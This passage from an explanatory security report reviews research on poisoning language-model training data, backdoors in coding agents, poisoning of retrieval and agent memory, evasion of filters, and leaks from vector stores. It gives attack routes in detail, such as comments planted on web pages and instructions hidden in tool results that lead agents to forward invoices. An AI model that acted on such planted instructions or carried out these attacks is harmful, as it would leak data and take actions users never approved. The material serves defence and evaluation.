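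Success with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the result does not show whether a larger collection would dilute the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a milder kind of poison, which made models favour one named entity over another without any trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Whether larger models are more vulnerable may therefore depend on the kind of poison.

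The agent experiment used about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish experiment, so it does not show that 250 are enough to plant a dangerous command. Its share of 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of the study's short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string at 4 billion parameters, running each amount once. Over 32 attempts, success fell from 20.0 per cent at the full amount to 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The difference between the two smaller amounts is probably due to chance. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tried.

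However, document counts from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens in the agent study and 1,680 in the gibberish study. The agent study's 2,500-document run therefore contained roughly 500,000 poisoned tokens. The attack barely worked in that run, although the gibberish attack worked reliably at every model size with slightly less poisoned text, 420,000 tokens.

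The smaller runs also do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a success rate of 20.8 per cent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The higher share of poison in the smaller dataset could explain the difference. It could also be chance, since ten times as many poisoned documents in the main experiment gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model an average success rate of only 4.0 per cent.

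### What theory predicts about scale

A theory paper from September 2026 examines a related question. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's general performance on clean text. They define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity over a matching clean model. In their own pretraining runs, it approximately followed

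Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. In a simple, smooth theory, a would equal 2, because a small shift away from the best parameters for clean data costs only the square of the shift. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

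To explain this, the paper analyses a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples. A high limit preserves more information but also gives the poison more weight. Let q describe how quickly extreme examples become rarer, with a higher q meaning fewer of them. At the best limit, the theory predicts:

- a = q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data
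- a = 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 with the first exponent and 100 with the second. A single poisoned example can badly distort a parameter that depends on only a few clean examples, but it has less effect when clean examples are plentiful.

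This neither supports nor contradicts the claim that a backdoor requires a near-constant number of poisoned documents, because Halder and colleagues do not measure whether a backdoor works. They also used larger shares of poisoned data than the attack studies did, and they caution that the law may not extend to very small shares. If it did, 250 documents would do less damage to general performance as the collection grew. The backdoor could still work, and it would be harder to notice in an average score.

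In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study backdoors in a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two groups. They calculate how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one group. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the model cannot adapt its internal features to the data, and as π^(−1/4) if it can, as modern networks do. When the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second.

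According to the paper, this is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues. However, it does not quite predict a constant number of poisoned examples, because a fixed number still needs a gradually stronger trigger as the collection grows. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a phrase in a text.

### Percentage limits and spot checks

A gate might allow up to 0.1 per cent of a collection's documents to be suspect. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the gibberish study come to about 260 million documents. The limit would permit 260,000 bad ones, more than 1,000 times the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor. To exclude 250, the limit would have to be below one in a million, and the developer would have to lower it whenever the collection grew. A percentage limit still makes sense for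 faults whose harm grows with their share, such as careless labelling, but it gives little protection against backdoors.

A limit on the absolute number of poisoned documents would not allow more of them as the collection grew, but the experiments do not establish a safe limit. The developer would also have to find the poisoned documents to count them.

One way to look for them is to read a random sample. If a fraction f of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one of them is

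1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the poisoned fraction f is about 0.00000096. A random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1 per cent chance of including a poisoned one, and a sample of a million has a 62 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance requires a sample of at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f), or about 3.1 million documents. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 26,000 hours.

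The table applies the same calculation to the agent study, again assuming that ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Documents in the collection | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 260 million | 3.1 million |
| Hu and colleagues, smallest amount with any success at 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 100 million | 120,000 |
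| Hu and colleagues, main experiment | 500,000 | 100 million | 600 |

A spot check could therefore easily turn up a document from the most successful agent attack, but the reviewer would still have to recognise it. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the required sample doubles, to 6.2 million in the first row. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a plausible technical note that mentions a command is much harder. Reviewers could not detect the number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues by reading them, because no single list looks wrong.

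### Capability tests

A release test that measures only the model's abilities would probably have passed the poisoned agents. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model. After post-training, the agents with the more effective poison chose the right first word of a command 67.2 per cent of the time, against 64.6 per cent for the clean agent. Seddik and Seddik's theory also predicts that small amounts of poison have little effect on ordinary accuracy, because the effect shrinks with the square of the poisoned fraction.

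Some backdoors leave traces. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that planting its backdoors changed how models behaved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is a weak signal, since almost any change in training can shift a benchmark score. *ToxScreen* also recovered some triggers from finished models, but these were only a few tokens long, and harder triggers remain untested.

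The result of a test also depends on when it is run. In the agent study, the rare string produced the command at a rate of 0.4 per cent over 32 attempts immediately after pretraining, and 13.1 per cent after the first stage of clean post-training. The researchers attribute the low initial rate to the conversation format used in the test, which the pretrained model had not yet learned. A supplier could test a base model for this backdoor, find almost nothing, and sell it to a company whose own harmless training then made the backdoor usable. The company would have to repeat the test on its finished agent.

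Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the provenance of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training set, not producing enough of it, which is a reason to focus on sources. But Hu and colleagues do not expect provenance checks to be enough. Since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to control what the agent does, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These controls can block a harmful command even when nobody has found the training documents that caused it.

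## What data filters catch and what they let through

In the poisoning experiments, the researchers put the harmful documents into the training set themselves. On the open web, an attacker has to get them into a dataset that developers use and then past the developers' filters. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an attacker could get material into published datasets. Later work has also tracked planted text through the filters.

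### Expired domains and timed edits

The study covered ten image collections published as lists of web addresses. In 2022 the researchers checked every domain on the lists for any that had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Newer lists had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

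To see whether so few images could do harm, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. They also bought six expired domains from each collection and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. They searched two of the collections for signs of earlier poisoning and found none.

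The researchers calculated the 6.5 per cent estimate for Wikipedia that the NSA guidance cites. Software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use the previous snapshot to predict when it will reach each article, usually to within about 30 minutes. For each article, the researchers took the probability that a malicious edit would still be there at the latest plausible copying time, and counted it as zero if the edit might come too late. With the best timing, the average over all articles was 6.5 per cent. Limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets, with a median of 8.2 per cent and a maximum of 25.3 per cent.

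Some of these weaknesses now have a remedy. Six of the image collections publish hashes of their images, and the downloading tool behind about three-quarters of the requests has an option to check them. But three large collections released after the paper's first version came without hashes. A strict check also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In 2023, 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 collection no longer matched. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

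### From a web comment to a training corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. About 97 per cent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* therefore examines a route into ordinary pages: the comments that outsiders can post under other people's articles. Its method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus as a product of three probabilities:

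P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the previous stage. The researchers scanned 181,857 archived pages for comment systems, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, and ran those copies through the tools used for Dolma 3. The last probability, 5.5 per cent, covers three filters together, which the table shows separately.

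| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The filters discarded almost 95 per cent of the pages that reached them, but this is weak evidence that they can detect poison. Only 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments survived. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly. Both results suggest that whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. The filters remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or not in English, as they were designed to. Since the Dolma 3 tools are public,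 an attacker could run them on candidate pages first and comment only on those that pass.

The inclusion rate is 0.13 per cent. If an attacker could reach that share of Common Crawl, it would amount to more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that worked in the gibberish experiment, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random. The attacker could skip most of those pages because they have no comment section. On pages that allow comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

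That figure probably overstates how easy the attack is. The 3.4 per cent covers all pages with a comment system, whether or not a stranger can post there. In the study's breakdown by platform, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, allowed posting without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the overall rate would fall from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent. Sites may also block automated posting in ways that an archived page does not show, and the researchers posted comments only on their own test sites. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

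### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisements were another possible route for an attack, but it failed, even though advertisers can pay to place text on thousands of sites without the owners approving each one. Common Crawl stores pages before their scripts have run, when most advertising slots are empty. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found no text advertisements in more than a million slots on archived pages. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, about three-quarters of the slots held advertisements in separate frames, which text extraction does not read. A further 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but in the cases the researchers inspected, it was automatic topic links or stray code. This protection is a side effect of how web advertising works and does not depend on anyone detecting an attack.

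Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training, which improves the prose and can also remove poison. To measure this, the researchers planted four kinds of poison in documents that had passed every filter, using more than 250 documents for each kind, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. Crude poison rarely survived: random characters after a trigger remained in 1.2 per cent of documents, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions remained in 1.0 per cent. But claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning.

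The fourth kind was meant to make a model give harmful answers after a trigger phrase. After rewriting, the harmful answers remained in 70.0 per cent of documents, but the trigger remained in only 6.7 per cent. Rewriting may therefore be a useful defence against backdoors with rare triggers. A trigger that is an ordinary file path, like the one in the agent study, might survive more often, but the experiment didn't include one.

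### Does a larger model keep more of the poison?

Gaps in the filters would matter less if later training removed poison from large models. Larger models kept a smaller share of the bias planted in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, but they were more vulnerable to the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues. These results are hard to compare because the studies also differed in the amount of poison, the later training and the measure of success.

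| | *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Favouring one company over a rival, without a trigger | Issuing an attacker's command after a trigger |
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Pretraining text | About 2.6 to 52 billion tokens, rising with model size | 100 billion tokens at every size |
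| Poison at a rate of 0.1% | About 2.6 to 52 million tokens, repeating 40 short texts | About 100 million tokens in varied documents |
| Later training | Sample answers for chat and safety | Sample answers, preferences and command-line tasks |
| Measure | Which of two answers the model rates as more probable | Whether any of 32 attempts produces the command |
| Trend with size | A smaller share of the effect remains | The success rate rises |

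Larger models were no less affected by the biased claims during pretraining. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the shift towards the favoured company was about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. At 0.001 per cent, it was 3.0 points in the smallest and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model lost a greater proportion of this bias during instruction tuning, which is training on sample answers to requests. After tuning, the shift at the higher rate was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. At the lower rate, it was 1.8 and 2.3 points, so the largest model did not end up less biased. Each score came from only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so differences this small could be due to chance.

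The later training also taught different skills in the two studies. Instruction tuning on chat data trains a model to answer questions, so it could correct how the model compares two companies. In the agent study, the sample answers taught the model to issue commands, a skill the backdoor depended on. For the largest agents with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after this stage. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better preserve a rare association through later training, but they have not tested that explanation separately.

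Neither study isolates the effect of size. In the first, larger models trained on more text and therefore on more poisoned text. In the second, every model trained on the same text, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Both results could hold, since large models may lose a mild bias but keep a specific command. Testing this would require planting both behaviours in the same models and giving them the same later training. A model's large size is not yet a good reason for a developer to relax its filters.

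The studies also had different results for disguised poison. The agent backdoor worked best when ordinary prose described it. But the biased claims had no lasting effect on the largest model when the researchers removed the labels marking them as questions and answers. The shift after tuning was −0.3 points, compared with 2.6 when the labels were kept. Removing the labels makes poison harder to filter, but it also made the poison less durable, at least for this behaviour.

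### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers can also use filtering itself as a safeguard, removing documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can teach it a subject it never learned. These filters target a whole subject, and the documents they remove are usually genuine.

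In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, targeting text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of specialist terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of those in pretraining and 9.36 per cent of those in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the unwanted material, and removed 4.96 per cent of that stage. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. Filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same total amount of text.

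O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models scored at about chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge, the filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered model. However, the researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

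Retraining did not easily restore the removed knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected only after pretraining, whose safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many and that a determined attacker could continue. They expect getting good training material to be the bigger obstacle, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

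But filtered models did well on questions they could not answer from memory when they were given a research abstract that contained the answer. A model connected to a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use supplied text, and worked well in combination with filtering. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

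Anthropic's own test had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a classifier scored above a threshold. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. As guessing would score 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

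(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

At that threshold, no test of harmless abilities showed a significant drop, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. Chen and colleagues left to future work the questions of resistance to fine-tuning and the use of supplied text. The two studies used different models, subjects and thresholds, so the smaller effect does not mean that Anthropic's classifier was worse.

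Anthropic's researchers had no labelled documents for choosing a filter, so they compared classifiers on examples written by a language model. A large model given written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are actually harmful, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus. But when the researchers added the large model as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions instead of lower. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the model-written examples. If a release depends on a filter, the developer should test the filter on documents from the actual corpus and check what the trained model knows.

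Newer filtering methods remove individual tokens within documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this by removing medical content. It reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for models with 1.8 billion parameters, meaning that they would need vastly more computation to reach a given level in the subject. The effect was stronger in larger models. This result concerns knowledge that the filter removed, so it does not show that large models are safer when poisoned data gets through.

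Removing a subject from the training data also does not reliably change how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from an earlier project, which had filtered out toxic and harmful text, were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which a model can show without specialist knowledge.

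### False alarms and misses

A filter for a dangerous subject can afford to be crude. It can discard 8 per cent of a corpus without obvious harm, and if it misses a few documents the model will probably learn little from them. A filter for backdoors has to find a handful of documents that may look ordinary. Suppose that 250 of the 260 million documents in the earlier calculation are poisoned, and that the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean documents. The number of false alarms is then

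0.01 × 260,000,000 = 2.6 million

to catch at most 250 poisoned documents. Even if the filter catches every one, only about one flagged document in 10,400 is poisoned.

The effect of false positives depends on what the developer does with flagged documents. Discarding them removes 1 per cent of the corpus, much less than the biology filter removed, although the loss may fall mostly on particular subjects or groups of writers. Checking them by hand at 30 seconds each would take about 21,700 hours, slightly less than the random spot check worked out earlier. If a data gate rejected any corpus with a flagged document, no web-scale corpus would pass. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

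Missed documents are the more serious problem for security. If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to survive has to get

250 / (1 − r)

of them as far as the filter. The table assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each one.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Survivors if the attacker plants 250 | Documents needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
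| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

A filter that catches 90 per cent would defeat an attacker who planted 250 documents, because only 25 would remain and even 100 were too few in the gibberish experiment. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant ten times as many. In the comment attack, that would mean posting about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300, which might still be possible with automated posting. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall", where recall is the share r. They consider this especially hard to achieve against their own poison, which contains no unusual string to search for when it uses the file-path trigger.

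A developer can estimate what share of poisoned documents a filter catches by planting harmless imitations in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the filter removes. The estimate holds only for the kinds of poison the developer thought to imitate. An attacker who can run the same filter can keep rewriting a document until it passes, and the developer's test would not include such documents.

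## Experiments on retrieval and input data

Training-data filters do not affect the documents a system looks up after release. The model may repeat the contents of a bad document to everyone who asks a matching question until somebody notices the document and deletes it. Whether that happens depends on how the system selects the text given to the model.

### How retrieval works

When the company in the example connects its files to the assistant, the system handles them in four steps.

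1. Software splits each file into short passages.
2. An encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The company stores the vectors in a database.
3. When an employee asks a question, the encoder converts the question too, and a retriever ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's vector.
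4. The system places the top-ranked passages before the language model, together with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score behind the ranking as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the question, T is a passage, f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (often the same one), and Sim measures how close two vectors are, for example by the angle between them. The model sees only the k passages with the highest scores.

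The retrieval score measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true or who may read it. A forged travel policy written around the question "What is the hotel limit in Paris?" can outrank the genuine policy, which may mention Paris only once in a long passage on expenses. A salary list can rank first for an employee's question about pay, and the model will receive it unless the software removes passages the employee is not allowed to open. Splitting files into passages can make both problems worse, because a passage may lose the heading that marked its file as superseded or confidential.

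### Five planted texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add texts to a collection but could not read the collection or query the language model. To succeed, a planted text must rank among the top k passages for the target question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeated the question would rank highly but supply no answer. The researchers wrote their texts to meet both conditions.

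The main test used Natural Questions, a public set of questions, with a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts. With five planted texts per question, the attack success rate was 97 per cent, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever. Five older attacks all stayed below 70 per cent. The researchers also tested paraphrasing and a filter for unusual-looking text as defences, and found both insufficient.

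Five texts are about 0.0002 per cent of that collection, but their share matters less here than the number of passages the model is given. The usual test set-up, also used in *GuardRAG* (2026), retrieves five passages, so five planted texts can fill all five places. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the PoisonedRAG attack works only when planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. A fact that appears in many documents is therefore harder to attack than one that appears in a single policy file, which is the case for many of a company's internal rules. Some later attacks need only one planted text.

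Random spot checks are as weak here as they are against rare poison in training data. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five texts, reviewers would have to read 45 per cent of the collection, or about 1.2 million texts. Searching with the retriever itself is more efficient. A planted text works only if it ranks near the top for its target question, so a reviewer who asks that question will find it among the retrieved passages. Checking the company's 200 most important questions this way would require reading 1,000 passages. The check covers only those questions, in roughly that wording, and only the documents in the collection on that day.

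### How well defences work

Many defences screen retrieved passages just before the model reads them. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested several on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a fairly small model from 2024. For each question they compared answers with and without poison, and with and without the defence.

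TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, reduced the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 96 to 32 when there were five planted texts per HotpotQA question. With one planted text, the result depended on the scoring method. A text search counts every answer that mentions the claim, even if the answer rejects it, so Dahal and Xiong also had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the claim.

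| Defence, with one planted text | HotpotQA: mentions the claim | HotpotQA: endorses it | Natural Questions: mentions the claim | Natural Questions: endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be wary of unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA according to the text search, because it removed the claim from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. When the researchers read those 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the improvements but only 6 of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the claim while questioning or rejecting it. The judge has limits too, and left about ten answers in each HotpotQA condition undecided.

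The instruction to be wary made the results worse on both sets of questions. A company that relies on a sentence in the prompt to protect its assistant should test whether the sentence helps.

The number of planted texts also changes which defences work. One detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores, stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted text, but none when there were five. This is probably because one planted text stands out from four genuine ones, while five leave no genuine texts for comparison. Dahal and Xiong also built an attack in which the planted passage produces the false answer only when combined with a genuine passage. A reviewer who examined documents one at a time could easily approve the planted passage.

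Published results may make filters look better than they are. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report how many genuine documents the filter rejected at the setting its designers would use. Many of the evaluations also used test poison with an artificial feature that gives it away. When Kumar and Sahaym removed only that feature, the share of poison that one published filter missed rose from 19 to 76 per cent, while 93 per cent of the altered texts were still retrieved. Their own filter did no better against an attacker who knew how it worked, letting through 97.7 per cent of the planted documents. A gate that relies on a filter should therefore set maximum rates for missed poison and false alarms, both measured at the same setting, and should require tests on poison that the filter's designers did not write.

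These experiments are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how often attacks on a company's assistant will succeed. *GuardRAG* extends the tests to newer models, including GPT-5, but uses the same three public question sets as *PoisonedRAG*. A company's internal files differ from encyclopaedia articles, and the attacker might be an employee who knows exactly which document to imitate.

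### Agents that remember

An agent with memory saves notes from one session and retrieves them in later ones, so it adds to its own retrieval data. An email with the false claim that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address might cause one leak in an agent without memory. If an agent with memory records the claim as a preference, it may forward every later invoice too.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured this with GPT-5.6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, and five open-source memory systems. The agent worked through series of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a fresh session for each task. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They counted a run as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session, when the instruction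 could reach it only through memory. In a second set of runs, they used malicious instructions that another model had improved through repeated trials.

| Memory system | Runs affected, ordinary poison | Runs affected, improved poison |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |

The differences arise largely after storage. Four of the systems stored the ordinary poison in some form almost every time, but Graphiti retrieved it in only 33 per cent of later sessions, compared with 90 per cent for A-MEM. In one inspected Graphiti run, the database held the instruction word for word, but the search returned extracted facts that left it out. Inspecting stored memory can therefore give a different result from testing what the agent retrieves.

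Poison also spread within memory, because an agent that retrieved the instruction and acted on it could write a new entry about what it had done. With A-MEM and the improved poison, about 63 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these new entries. Deleting the original entry would leave the new ones in place, whereas deleting a bad document normally ends its effect.

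A long history of harmless use weakened the attack. The researchers filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and then ran a longer mixture of tasks. The poison had no later effect in Letta, but it still affected 45 per cent of runs in Memora. It affected no more than about 5 per cent of the later tasks in any system. This supports the criticism in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) that an earlier attack was tested largely in idealised settings. That attack reportedly succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on most datasets.

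Yang and colleagues did not test defences, but *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, did. Poisoned memory shifted 55 to 67 per cent of responses towards the attacker's goal without a defence, and 27 per cent when software sanitised the memory. Tool results and messages from other agents caused more corruption than text from users, so filtering only user text would miss the more dangerous channels. Restricting what the agent saves is another option, but according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the eager saving and retrieval that make memory easier to poison also help agents with long tasks.

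### Leaks from the retrieval store

Confidential text can leak through the answers, through the stored vectors, or through gaps in permissions.

An outsider needs only the chat window to attack a retrieval system through its answers. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues prompted a system until it leaked its retrieval database. It also cites Naseh and colleagues, who could infer whether a particular document was in the collection from the answers to 30 natural questions. Confirming that a document exists can itself do harm, for instance if it is a plan for redundancies.

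Some organisations keep only vectors, which look like meaningless numbers, to avoid storing personal text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) warns that they may be keeping recoverable text without realising it. In one experiment cited in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token inputs exactly from their vectors. That attack required a separate recovery model for each encoder, trained on 5 million pairs of passages and vectors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that works across encoders without such retraining. The paper reports a leakage rate above 80 per cent for every encoder tested on emails from the former energy company Enron.

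An attacker first has to obtain the vectors, for example by breaking into the database or working for the company that hosts it. The 92 per cent figure is for passages of 32 tokens, which is only a sentence or two, so it does not show that an attacker could reproduce a long report word for word. A partial recovery may still reveal a name, a diagnosis or a price. The safe rule is to give vectors the same sensitivity label, access limits and deletion date as their source text. A reviewer can check before release that the database follows this rule.

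Permissions can fail even when nobody attacks the database. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of a protocol for connecting models to tools, cites industry guidance that mixing data with different access restrictions in one vector index can cause leaks. The survey lists two remedies, a separate index for each customer or a filter on the results. The filter has to act before the passages reach the model. If the model receives a confidential passage with an instruction to keep it secret, the passage stays secret only if the model obeys that instruction, even when other instructions conflict with it.

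*Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a test that a company could adapt. The test uses three imaginary departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and 300 questions, each from one department about another's documents. The result is the number of questions that return at least one forbidden passage. As in the earlier example of sampling files, a system that leaked on 1 per cent of such questions would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no leaks in the test.

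Checking only the access rights of the person who asks may not be enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts email replies. The user may be allowed to read a file that the recipient is not. The people who will see an answer can change with each message, so no review before release can list them all. Stronger protections exist for retrieval systems, such as adding noise to hide individual records or searching encrypted data, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that they commonly reduce usefulness, speed or the quality of results.

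### Designing for untrusted content

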